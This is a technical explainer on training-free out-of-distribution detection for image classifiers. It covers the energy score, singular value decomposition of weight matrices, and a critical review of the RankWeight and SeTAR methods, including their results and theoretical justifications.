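# Training-free out-of-distribution detection from the low-rank spectrum of pretrained weights

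## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and decomposing a weight matrix

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a trained model comes from outside the distribution the model learned from. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are trained to tell a fixed list of classes apart. If a photograph shows something that belongs to none of those classes, a detector should flag it before anyone acts on the classifier's label. Inputs from the known classes are in-distribution (ID), and everything else is OOD. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) give the examples of a self-driving car approaching an emergency scene and foreign material appearing on a food-sorting line.

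Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning that engineers add them to a trained network. A few of these split one of the network's weight matrices into simple pieces ordered by size. They treat some pieces as tied to familiar data and others as sensitive to unfamiliar data, but their designers disagree about which pieces are which.

### Why a classifier can be confident about an unknown class

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

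$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. Because the probabilities add up to one over the known classes, no probability is left for "none of these". If a cat-or-dog network receives a picture of a fox, its output reflects only whether the fox's features favour dog over cat. The exponential magnifies any preference, so with two classes, a lead of 5 in the logits already means a confidence above 99%.

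Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a related theorem for networks whose activation function passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. When almost any input is scaled up, it eventually stays inside one region, so the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the scaling and the confidence in one class tends to 100%. The theorem assumes only the mild condition that no two classes have identical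 linear parts in a region, but it also assumes an unbounded input space. Because pixel values are bounded, the theorem gives a reason to expect overconfidence on unfamiliar images but doesn't prove it.

### Scores, thresholds and how to read the results

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input, with higher values meaning more familiar, and accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as a baseline score. It works better than the 91% figure suggests, because a detector only has to score familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen real digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

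That last number is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Random guessing gets 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better, and random guessing gets 95%.

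The FPR95 and the AUROC can disagree. In one comparison in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested a network trained on ten classes of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), with close-up textures as the outliers. Replacing softmax confidence with a different score improved the FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened the AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use.

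Neither measure depends on how common outliers are, but the share of alarms that are false does. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 33% and 1% of 10,000 incoming images are OOD. It catches 67 of the 100 outliers but also rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so only about one alarm in eight is correct.

Results also depend on the outliers. Researchers separate near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the ID data, from far-OOD inputs, which clearly differ from it. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Krumpl and colleagues count the test sets SSB-Hard and NINCO as near-OOD, and iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD. Results depend on the network too. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that differed only in their training. No detector performed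 best in every case, so a score reported on one network is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another.

### The energy score

The score that Liu and colleagues put in place of softmax confidence is the energy score, the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

(Liu and colleagues define energy with the opposite sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy. Here higher always means more familiar.) The energy score is a smooth version of the largest logit, and its relation to softmax confidence is exact:

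$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k f_k - S$$

Familiar inputs tend to have both a high maximum logit and a high energy score. Softmax confidence depends on the difference between the two, so much of the useful signal cancels. For example, the invented logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) differ by 5 in every entry. They give identical softmax probabilities, but the first set's energy score is higher by exactly 5. Liu and colleagues compare a real CIFAR-10 photograph with an image of a house number. The two images had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

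On the same CIFAR-10 network, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Near-OOD inputs remain hard to detect. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) reports that the energy score on an ImageNet ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 89.5% on far-OOD data and only 75.9% on near-OOD data.

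Energy and softmax confidence are computed from the logits alone, so neither can use information that the final layer discards when it maps features to logits. How much the layer discards depends on its weight matrix.

### Splitting a layer into singular components

A linear layer takes a vector of features $h$ and computes $Wh$, usually adding a constant vector. The matrix $W$ has one row per output and one column per input feature. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum of pieces:

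$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each piece is a singular component. The $v_i$, the right singular vectors, are directions in the input space of the layer; the $u_i$, the left singular vectors, are directions in its output space. Within each set the vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Applying the layer to $h$ gives

$$Wh = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i^\top h)\, u_i$$

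For each $i$, the layer takes the component of $h$ along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The singular values are therefore gains. The largest is the most the layer can stretch any input of length one, and Chen proves in *Matrix norm and low-rank approximation* that the input $v_1$ attains this maximum. The layer's spectrum is the list of its singular values in descending order.

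A layer small enough to work by hand has two outputs and three input features:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wh = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 3 and 1, and the singular vectors are the coordinate axes. If the outputs are logits, the energy score is $\log(e^3 + e^2) \approx 3.31$. Deleting the largest component changes the logits to (0, 2) and the energy score to 2.13. Deleting only the smallest changes them to (3, 0) and the score to 3.05. Changing the third feature from 5 to 500 affects none of these numbers.

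Convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, store their weights in a four-dimensional array that must be flattened into a matrix before an SVD. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the usual method, which puts all the weights for each output channel in one row. A layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3-by-3 filters becomes a matrix of 512 rows and 4,608 columns. Its right singular vectors describe small patches of the layer's input, whereas those of a final layer describe a summary of the whole image.

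### The best approximation of lower rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. Dropping the smallest components gives a low-rank approximation, and a theorem from psychology shows in what sense it is the best available. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, had in mind a table of test scores, with tests as rows and people as columns, and wanted to explain it by a few underlying factors. They proved that the matrix of rank $r$ closest to $W$ is the one that keeps the $r$ largest components and sets the rest to zero:

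$$W_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \|W - W_r\|_F^2 = \sum_{i>r} \sigma_i^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The solution is unique unless $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{r+1}$ are equal. In the small example, keeping only the largest component leaves a squared error of 1 out of a total of 10. The same truncation also minimizes the worst-case error over inputs of length one, as explained in lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC). This worst-case error is $\sigma_{r+1}$, the first singular value dropped.

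The theorem concerns the entries of the matrix, all weighted equally, and does not involve inputs. Each component adds $\sigma_i (v_i^\top h)$ to the output, which is the gain times the amount of input along that direction. In the example, an input of 10 along the second axis and 1 along the first would make the "small" component contribute 10 and the "large" one 3. The size of a singular value therefore does not by itself show whether a component is noise or meaningful. Either claim requires evidence about data.

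### Directions that cannot reach the output

The right singular vectors with non-zero singular values span the row space of $W$. Every direction perpendicular to all of them belongs to the null space, which the layer maps to zero. Any feature vector splits into a row-space part, which fixes the output, and a null-space part, which has no effect on it. (In the example, the null space is the third axis.)

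A classifier's final linear layer, its classification head, often has a large null space because it has more input features than classes. Zöngür and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose head turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits. A matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of rows, so at most 1,000 independent directions can influence the logits and at least 1,048 cannot. If the head had ten classes and the same features, at least 2,038 independent directions would have no influence.

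*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) shows that energy scores cannot distinguish a familiar feature vector from an unfamiliar one if their difference lies in the null space. The logits are then identical, and so is the energy, however far apart the two vectors are. The paper also finds a milder form of this weakness along the direction with the smallest non-zero singular value $\sigma_{\min}$. Moving a distance $d$ in that direction changes the logits by a vector of length only $d\,\sigma_{\min}$, and the energy score by at most that amount. Both results follow from linear algebra and hold for any such head. Whether real outliers differ from real ID images mainly along those directions is an empirical question.

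### Three decompositions that look alike

Papers on OOD detection apply SVD, or the closely related principal component analysis (PCA), to at least three different things, and "the top singular direction" means something different for each.

The spectrum of the weights is the same for every input image, so it only has to be computed once. The ResNet-50 head has at most 1,000 non-zero singular values, and its leading right singular vector is the feature direction that the head amplifies most.

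Each input has its own feature map, and therefore its own spectrum. Before ResNet-50 averages its features over the image, they form a matrix of 2,048 channels by 49 positions, which has at most 49 non-zero singular values. In *RankFeat&RankWeight*, Song, Wang and Sebe (2023) decompose both feature maps and weight matrices. Their RankFeat method computes an SVD for each test image and deletes the largest component of its feature map, whereas RankWeight deletes the largest component of a weight matrix once. They observed that feature maps of OOD images tend to have a larger top singular value than those of ID images. Extending this observation from activations to weights would require separate evidence.

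PCA describes a dataset, here the feature vectors of many training images, by the directions along which it varies most. Subtracting the mean of the vectors and taking the SVD of the result gives these directions, as San José State University's *SVD* summary notes. PRISM, a recent detector of this type, comes from *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). It keeps the high-variance directions as a model of familiar data and uses the remainder, called the residual, as one sign of unfamiliarity.

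A PCA residual contains directions along which training features vary little, while the head's null space contains directions that don't affect the logits. The two can differ because features can vary a lot in a direction that the head maps to zero. Zöngür and colleagues compared the SVD of the head with the PCA of the training features on ResNet-50, using the feature direction that raises all logits by the same amount and so leaves the softmax output unchanged. In the SVD, this direction aligned almost perfectly with the singular vector that has the smallest non-zero singular value. In the PCA, it overlapped with many high-variance directions, most strongly with the one of highest variance.

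### Training-free is weaker than weights-only

A training-free detector requires no gradient updates to the weights, but it may still edit them by other means and use data. SeTAR, which Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe as training-free, removes small components from many layers of a model that matches images with text. It tries cuts of between 0 and 40% in each layer and keeps those that lower a loss on ID validation images. The detector of Zöngür and colleagues is also post-hoc, but it compares each test input with a random tenth of the training set.

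A weights-only detector computes its score from only the weights and the test input, for example by deleting one component from a layer and then computing the energy score. Turning that score into a decision requires a threshold, and the standard rule, which accepts 95% of ID inputs, needs ID examples. A user could run 1,000 familiar images through the network, sort their scores, and set the threshold at about the fiftieth lowest. Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so this need for ID data is easy to overlook in papers that report it. Choosing settings, such as which layer to edit, can also involve data, though less visibly. In their 56-model comparison, Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors that had such settings on a validation set containing both ID and OOD samples, which a user who has no idea what the outliers will look like cannot do.

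### Four uses of the same decomposition

Song and colleagues remove the largest component of a deep layer's weights because they think it contributes to false confidence on OOD inputs. Li and colleagues remove the smallest components, which they consider unnecessary and a source of sensitivity to noise. Null-space detectors leave the weights unchanged and measure how much of a feature vector the head maps to zero. Zöngür and colleagues use the head's singular vectors as coordinates and compare a test input with stored training examples along the directions that barely affect the logits.

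## Removing the largest weight component to reduce false confidence

In *RankFeat* (2022), Song, Sebe and Wang found that unfamiliar images tend to produce feature maps with an unusually large first singular value, and they subtracted the corresponding component from every image's features. A year later, they extended this idea to the weights by removing the largest component of a weight matrix, which only has to be done once for all images.

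The argument for removing the largest weight component is that a single direction late in the network gives outliers much of their false confidence. Familiar images also activate many other directions, so removing that one should reduce the network's confidence only a little on familiar images but a lot on outliers.

### Large first components in unfamiliar feature maps

Let $X$ be a late feature map, with one row per channel and one column per position in the image, and let $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ be its singular values. Song and colleagues observed that only $s_1$ tends to differ much between ID and OOD images.

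The share of $s_1^2$ in the sum of all squared singular values roughly indicates the size of the effect. In the 2023 paper, Song and colleagues report an average share of 28.6% for ImageNet images, the familiar data. The averages were higher for four sets of outliers: the scene collections Places (35.2%) and SUN (35.8%), iNaturalist (38.7%) and Textures (42.2%).

Training seems to produce most of the gap in $s_1$ between ID and OOD images. When Song and colleagues gave the network random weights, the two kinds of image had similar singular values, and the gap widened as training went on. They conjecture that a trained network detects more patterns in a familiar image than in an unfamiliar one, which spreads the familiar image's features over more singular directions. The images themselves may explain some of the gap. A close-up of a texture looks much the same everywhere, so the columns of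 its feature map should resemble each other, and such a matrix has one dominant component regardless of what the network has learned.

RankFeat subtracts the first component and runs the rest of the network on what is left:

$$X' = X - s_1\, p_1 q_1^\top, \qquad S(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(X')}$$

Here $p_1$ and $q_1$ are the first left and right singular vectors of $X$, and the score is the energy of the new logits. After the subtraction, the predicted class changed for most OOD images but stayed the same for most ID images.

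A full SVD for every image is slow, but RankFeat uses only the first component. Power iteration finds it by starting from a random vector, multiplying alternately by $X$ and $X^\top$, and rescaling to length one after each multiplication. Every round multiplies the part of the vector along direction $i$ by $s_i^2$, so the first direction soon dominates. With 20 rounds, the processing time per image fell from 18.0 to 9.2 milliseconds, while the FPR95 rose only from 39.69% to 39.75%.

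Those figures come from testing ResNetv2-101, a 101-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, against the same four outlier sets. The unmodified energy score had an average FPR95 of 71.03%. RankFeat lowered it to 39.69% when applied after Block 4, the last of the network's four groups of layers, and to 45.80% when applied after Block 3. Averaging the logits from the two versions lowered it further, to 36.80%.

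RankFeat's performance depends heavily on the depth at which it is applied. After Block 1 or Block 2, it did worse than leaving the features alone, with FPR95s of 76.65% and 73.23%. Song and colleagues attribute this to early features carrying less information about what is in the image. Even after Block 4, the results on iNaturalist were mixed, as the FPR95 improved from 64.91% to 46.54% but the AUROC fell from 88.48% to 81.49%.

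### One subtraction from the weights

RankWeight applies the same operation to a weight matrix $M$, taken from the last layer with weights before the classification head. An engineer computes the first singular component of $M$, subtracts it, and puts the result back into the network:

$$M' = M - \sigma_1\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

The detector then runs each test image through the edited network and computes the energy of the logits. This procedure uses no training data, so RankWeight is a weights-only detector.

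Although the edit is the same for every image, its effect is not. For an activation vector $h$ entering the layer,

$$M'h = Mh - \sigma_1 (v_1^\top h)\, u_1$$

The change always lies along $u_1$, but its size depends on the component of $h$ along $v_1$. RankWeight can separate familiar from unfamiliar images only through differences in that component.

The small layer from the previous section, with singular values 3 and 1, shows how this could work if its outputs are treated as logits. Suppose a familiar input is (1, 3, 0) and an unfamiliar one is (1.2, 0, 0). Their logits are (3, 3) and (3.6, 0), and their energy scores are almost equal, at 3.69 and 3.63. Deleting the largest component changes the logits to (0, 3) and (0, 0) and the scores to 3.05 and 0.69, which makes the inputs easy to tell apart. But if the first input had been the unfamiliar one, the same deletion would have made it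 look much more familiar than the second. Linear algebra alone is not enough to determine which case applies to a real network.

Song and colleagues support their account by showing that most ID images kept their predicted labels after the largest weight component was deleted, while many OOD images changed theirs. This evidence is indirect. OOD images tend to have a smaller gap between the top logits, which is why softmax confidence works at all as a baseline, so many kinds of damage to a network would change their labels more often than those of ID images. A label can also change without the energy falling. A better test of whether the largest component is special would be to delete other components, chosen to disturb ID images equally, and compare the results.

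RankWeight takes little computation. It decomposes the weights once, before any images arrive, and then scores each image with an ordinary pass through the network. The edit changes the labels of some familiar images, so a user may want to keep the original classifier for its predictions. Running both adds little work because the two networks are identical up to the edited layer, and the formula above gives the edited output by subtracting a multiple of $u_1$ from the original output.

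### Which matrix the published code decomposes

The pseudo-code for RankWeight doesn't flatten the weights into a matrix before decomposing them. It passes the weights of the third convolution in the last unit of Block 4 directly to the SVD function of PyTorch, a neural network library. This function decomposes only the last two dimensions of the four-dimensional array, which are the height and width of each filter. This layer of ResNetv2-101 has 1-by-1 filters, so each matrix would be a single number, and removing its largest component would leave zero.

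In practice, the printed RankWeight code would stop with an error before doing any harm. Its subtraction step is the same as in RankFeat's pseudo-code and works only on three-dimensional arrays. RankFeat's pseudo-code flattens the features first, as does the RankFeat code in the separate software package detectors, but the RankWeight version has no such line.

The omission is easy to repair for this layer. Its filters are 1-by-1, so the only natural flattening is a matrix with one row for each of the 2,048 output channels and one column for each of the 512 input channels. The layer multiplies the activations at each position by exactly this matrix. Layers with larger filters are less clear-cut, because the singular values of the flattened filters generally differ from those of the whole convolution. Anyone reproducing RankWeight on such a layer has to choose without guidance from the pseudo-code.

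### The original results

Song and colleagues tested RankWeight alone and together with RankFeat. Each table cell gives the average FPR95 and then the average AUROC, both in percent, over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The first three networks classify ImageNet images, and the last two classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Network | Energy | RankWeight | RankFeat + RankWeight |
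|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetv2-101 | 71.03 / 82.74 | 52.95 / 88.24 | 16.13 / 96.20 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 61.70 / 76.85 | 47.92 / 84.55 | 37.64 / 90.10 |
| SqueezeNet | 67.65 / 77.11 | 60.51 / 75.76 | 45.29 / 88.87 |
| RepVGG-A0 | 71.18 / 73.42 | 63.18 / 82.09 | 38.50 / 89.35 |
| ResNet-56 | 81.95 / 63.37 | 47.07 / 84.34 | 33.04 / 91.40 |

On ResNetv2-101, the share of outliers that the detector missed (FPR95) fell from about 71% to 53% with RankWeight and to 16% with both removals. The 16% was an excellent result in 2023, and a striking one because neither removal alone got below 36%. RankWeight alone was only slightly better than GradNorm, an earlier detector with an FPR95 of 54.70% on the same network. GradNorm scores each input by the size of the gradient, with respect to the final layer's weights, that would move the softmax output toward uniform.

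The edit also helped on T2T-ViT-24, a transformer that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters over it. More than half of the improvement came from iNaturalist, where FPR95 dropped from 52.95% to 22.54%. On SUN, it dropped only from 68.55% to 61.76%.

Results were mixed on SqueezeNet, a very small network designed for mobile devices. RankWeight improved the average FPR95 by about seven points, but the average AUROC fell from 77.11% to 75.76%. The fall came entirely from iNaturalist, where AUROC dropped from 73.30% to 62.77% even though FPR95 improved slightly. AUROC rose on the other three datasets.

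RankWeight also clearly failed on RepVGG-A0 with Places as the outliers, raising the FPR95 from 59.71% to 77.80%, which the averages don't show. ResNet-56 has the biggest improvement in the table, but from a poor baseline. The energy score was often weak on SUN and Places's companion sets, and its AUROC on SUN was 49.33%, no better than guessing.

RankWeight did better on Species, a large collection of photographs of living things. Song and colleagues tested ResNetv2-101 on four groups from Species (protozoa, microorganisms, plants and molluscs) and found an average FPR95 of 70.88% for energy and 41.88% for RankWeight. Here RankWeight also beat RankFeat, whose best version reached 51.11%. Combining RankFeat and RankWeight gave 22.30%.

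These comparisons come from the paper that proposed the method, and none of its ImageNet tests used SSB-Hard or NINCO, the near-OOD sets described earlier. Later tests have been less favourable. For example, *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that RankWeight had a lower AUROC than plain energy on a fine-tuned ResNet-50.

### Combining the edit with other detectors

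RankWeight changes the network rather than the scoring formula, so it can be combined with most other detectors. On ResNetv2-101, it lowered GradNorm's average FPR95 from 54.70% to 29.99% and raised its AUROC from 86.71% to 93.93%.

RankWeight lowered the FPR95 of ASH, a detector that sets many activations to zero and rescales the rest, from 31.44% to 15.46%, slightly better than RankWeight combined with RankFeat. The combination with ASH isn't weights-only, because the ASH settings depend on statistics of the ID data. RankWeight also lowered the FPR95 of two detectors that limit or reshape activations, ReAct (from 57.66% to 36.12%) and VRA (from 30.85% to 17.75%).

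Removing the largest component improved the average results of all four detectors. Song and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across all the test sets, but VRA became slightly worse on Textures, where its FPR95 rose from 23.88% to 24.82%. ReAct, ASH and VRA all change the activations and then compute the energy score, so only GradNorm's gain is evidence that the removal does more than correct some quirk of that score. All four tests used the same network, so they provide little evidence about whether its largest component is typical.

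Applying RankWeight to more layers did not help. Song and colleagues combined RankFeat with RankWeight on the last one, two or three layers, and the average FPR95 was 16.13% with one layer, 16.63% with two and 17.20% with three. They conclude that one layer is enough and that overconfidence is more likely to arise in the last layer before the head.

The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second goes further than this test allows. All three versions edit the last layer, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of editing only an earlier layer. The differences are also small and uneven. Going from one layer to two slightly improved the FPR95 on SUN, Places and Textures, and the average got worse only because the FPR95 on iNaturalist rose from 12.97% to 16.66%.

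### A lower ceiling on the energy score

Song and colleagues support both methods with an upper bound on the energy score. The bound for RankFeat starts from the fact that energy cannot exceed the largest logit by more than $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The logits come from averaging the feature map over its $P$ positions and applying the head, with weights $W$ and constants $b$. Writing the feature map as a sum of singular components and bounding each one separately gives, in the 2022 paper by Song and colleagues,

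$$S_{\text{RankFeat}}(x) < \frac{1}{P}\Big(\sum_i s_i - s_1\Big)\|W\|_\infty + \|b\|_\infty + \log K$$

where $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of $W$, and $\|b\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute constant.

The factor $1/P$ should be $1/\sqrt{P}$. If a component is equally strong at every position, its right singular vector has entries of $1/\sqrt{P}$, so their average is also $1/\sqrt{P}$. The corrected bound is looser but depends on the singular values in the same way, so the argument can proceed.

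Since $s_1$ tends to be larger for OOD images, subtracting it lowers their bound more, which gives some reason to expect RankFeat to reduce false confidence. But this doesn't explain why ID images would end up with higher scores than OOD images. Song and colleagues observe that the remaining singular values are very similar for the two groups, so the bound is higher for OOD images before the subtraction and about equal for both groups afterwards. They say they intend the analysis as an aid to understanding, not as a strict guarantee.

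For RankWeight the difficulty is worse. Let $H(x)$ be the matrix of activations entering the edited layer, so that the layer produces $X = MH(x)$. The singular values of a product satisfy

$$\sigma_i(MH) \le \sigma_1(M)\,\sigma_i(H)$$

Once the first component of $M$ is gone, its second singular value $\sigma_2$ takes over as the largest. If $A(x)$ collects everything in the bound that depends on the input, the two bounds are

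$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) \le \sigma_1 A(x) + C, \qquad S_{\text{RankWeight}}(x) \le \sigma_2 A(x) + C$$

with $C = \|b\|_\infty + \log K$. Song and colleagues conclude that RankWeight tightens the bound, because it multiplies the part that depends on the input by $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$, which is at most one.

But that ratio depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image, and the edit doesn't change which of two images has the higher bound. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how the scores rank the images, so neither would change if the scores moved exactly as their bounds do. The bound therefore can't explain any drop in FPR95, including one from 71% to 53%.

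It is also only an upper bound, so deleting the largest component can raise an individual score. In the small example layer, the input (−1, 1, 0) has logits (−3, 1) and an energy score of 1.02. Deleting the largest component changes the logits to (0, 1) and raises the score to 1.31.

The derivation also leaves out parts of the network. Each unit of a ResNet adds its input to its output through a shortcut, so the feature map is not just $MH$. ResNetv2-101 normalizes the features between Block 4 and the averaging step, which counteracts changes in their overall scale. These omissions matter less than the constant ratio, because correcting them would not by itself introduce a difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. That difference has to come from data, through the term $v_1^\top h$.

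### Moving closer to a random matrix

The second theoretical argument does use data. If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, its squared singular values, suitably scaled, follow a distribution called the Marchenko–Pastur law. A feature map that carries information should depart from this law because its entries are related. Song and colleagues sampled 1,000 ID and OOD feature matrices and measured how far their distributions were from a fitted Marchenko–Pastur distribution using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

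| Features after Block 4 | ID | OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.36 | 18.24 | 0.12 |
| Largest feature component removed | 17.07 | 15.79 | 1.28 |
| Largest weight component removed | 15.34 | 13.98 | 1.36 |

Before any edit, the ID and OOD features were about equally far from random. Deleting the largest weight component moved the OOD features closer to random by 4.26 and the ID features by only 3.02. Song and colleagues infer that the deleted component held more of the information in OOD features than in ID features.

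This is better support for RankWeight than the bound is, because it shows that the edit affects the two groups differently. It still falls short of explaining the detection results. The ID features moved about 70% as much as the OOD features. The figures are also averages, and detection depends on how much individual images from the two groups overlap. More importantly, the measurement covers only the shape of the spectrum and ignores the head. The energy score depends on the logits, and a feature map can become more like a random matrix without producing lower logits.

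Song and colleagues found the same pattern in Block 3, where removing a weight component moved OOD features 4.39 closer to the law and ID features 2.75 closer. An edit at the end of Block 4 cannot affect features computed before it, so these figures must come from an edit earlier in the network. The effect therefore doesn't seem to be limited to the final layer, which fits poorly with the claim that overconfidence arises mainly there.

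A more direct test would be to measure $v_1^\top h$ for many ID and OOD images and check whether removing its contribution lowers the OOD logits more than the ID logits. If it does, the largest component is a source of false confidence, at least in that network.

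## Removing the smallest weight components as noise

SeTAR does the reverse of RankWeight. It keeps the largest singular components of a weight matrix and deletes some of the smallest. Li and colleagues think the largest components hold what the model needs, while the smallest mainly make the model sensitive to irrelevant variation. SeTAR can edit every layer, and it uses labelled familiar images to decide how much to cut from each.

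### An idea from language models

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues trace the idea to LASER, a method for improving the factual answers of language models. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced individual weight matrices with low-rank approximations and measured how the answers changed. Their main test used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on factual questions, such as what a person's mother tongue is. Replacing just one matrix with a low-rank approximation raised the model's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%.

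The helpful cuts were mostly in the later feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, while cuts to the early ones hurt performance. The gains also varied between models and tasks. On the same questions, Llama 2 improved only from 35.6% to 37.6%, and on another set, GPT-J fell from 19.6% to 19.5%.

Sharma and colleagues then ran GPT-J with only the small components of the edited matrix, on questions that it had answered correctly only once those components were removed. The model gave either very common words, such as "the", or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that the small components store competing answers, which conflict with the large components and produce a generic word. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a related explanation, in which the generic word is one that often follows the previous word in ordinary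 text.

"Noise" is a loose description of what LASER deletes, because the small components contained learned information that interfered with this task. The questions were also about facts in GPT-J's training data, although the biggest gains were on facts that rarely appear there. These results don't show that deleting small components would make a model less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

Li and colleagues also argue that low-rank approximation makes a network more stable under small perturbations. For a small change $\delta$ in a layer's input, the output of the truncated layer changes by a vector whose squared length is

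$$\|W_r\,\delta\|^2 = \sum_{i \le r} \sigma_i^2\,(v_i^\top \delta)^2$$

The cut removes the terms with the smallest gains, so the response to the worst-case perturbation, which lies along $v_1$, is unchanged. For perturbations in random directions, the average squared response falls by the deleted components' share of $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$, which is 10% in the example layer with singular values 3 and 1. A cut can therefore improve stability much only if the irrelevant variation in real inputs lies along the deleted directions.

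### Scoring images against class names

Most of the SeTAR tests use CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network. Its developers trained the two together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

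The ID classes are whichever ones the user lists, and an image of anything else is OOD even if CLIP saw thousands like it in training. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a score for this setting called maximum concept matching (MCM). If $s_c$ is the cosine similarity between the image and class $c$, then

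$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is usually 1. This is softmax confidence applied to cosines. Because the cosines differ so little, the probabilities are nearly equal, and De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, show that the score is then approximately

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\Big(\max_c s_c - \operatorname{mean}_c s_c\Big)$$

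MCM therefore measures how much the best match exceeds the average match. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and a familiar image has a cosine of 0.30 with one class and 0.20 with all the others. Its score is 0.00110. An unfamiliar image with a best cosine of 0.24, and 0.20 for all the others, scores 0.00104. A threshold can separate these scores, although the difference is tiny.

Ming and colleagues found that softmax helps with CLIP, although the energy score tends to beat softmax confidence on ordinary classifiers. Their explanation is that an unfamiliar image has similar cosines with all the class names, while its largest cosine is often as high as a familiar image's. Softmax doesn't help with every set of classes, though. With 200 bird species as the familiar data, De la Jara and colleagues report an FPR95 of 23% for MCM and 2% for the largest logit, which keeps the absolute strength of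 the match. Shifting all the cosines equally doesn't affect MCM, even if the shift comes from editing CLIP's weights.

MCM also relies on a single vector for the whole image, so a known object among unknown ones can get a low score. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a local score computed from the image's patches, which form a 14-by-14 grid in the version of CLIP they use:

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + w\,S_{\text{local}}$$

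The local score is the highest softmax probability across all patches and classes. Li and colleagues set $w$ to 1 and use a slightly different formula, which finds each class's best-matching patch before applying the softmax.

### The greedy search

CLIP's two networks are transformers, each with 12 layers in the standard base version. Every layer has a feed-forward part with two matrices. The "up" matrix maps each vector into a wider space, and after a nonlinear step the "down" matrix maps the result back to the original width. SeTAR edits only the up matrices.

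For each of the 24 up matrices, SeTAR can remove between 0 and 40% of the components, in steps of five percentage points. That makes nine options per matrix and about $8 \times 10^{22}$ combinations, far too many to try. Li and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

1. Compute a loss on a set of familiar validation images with the unedited model.
2. Go to the top layer of the image network. Try each cut, always removing the smallest components first, and compute the loss again.
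3. Keep the cut with the lowest loss, or leave the matrix alone if no cut beats the best loss so far.
4. Move down one layer with the earlier cuts still in place, and repeat.
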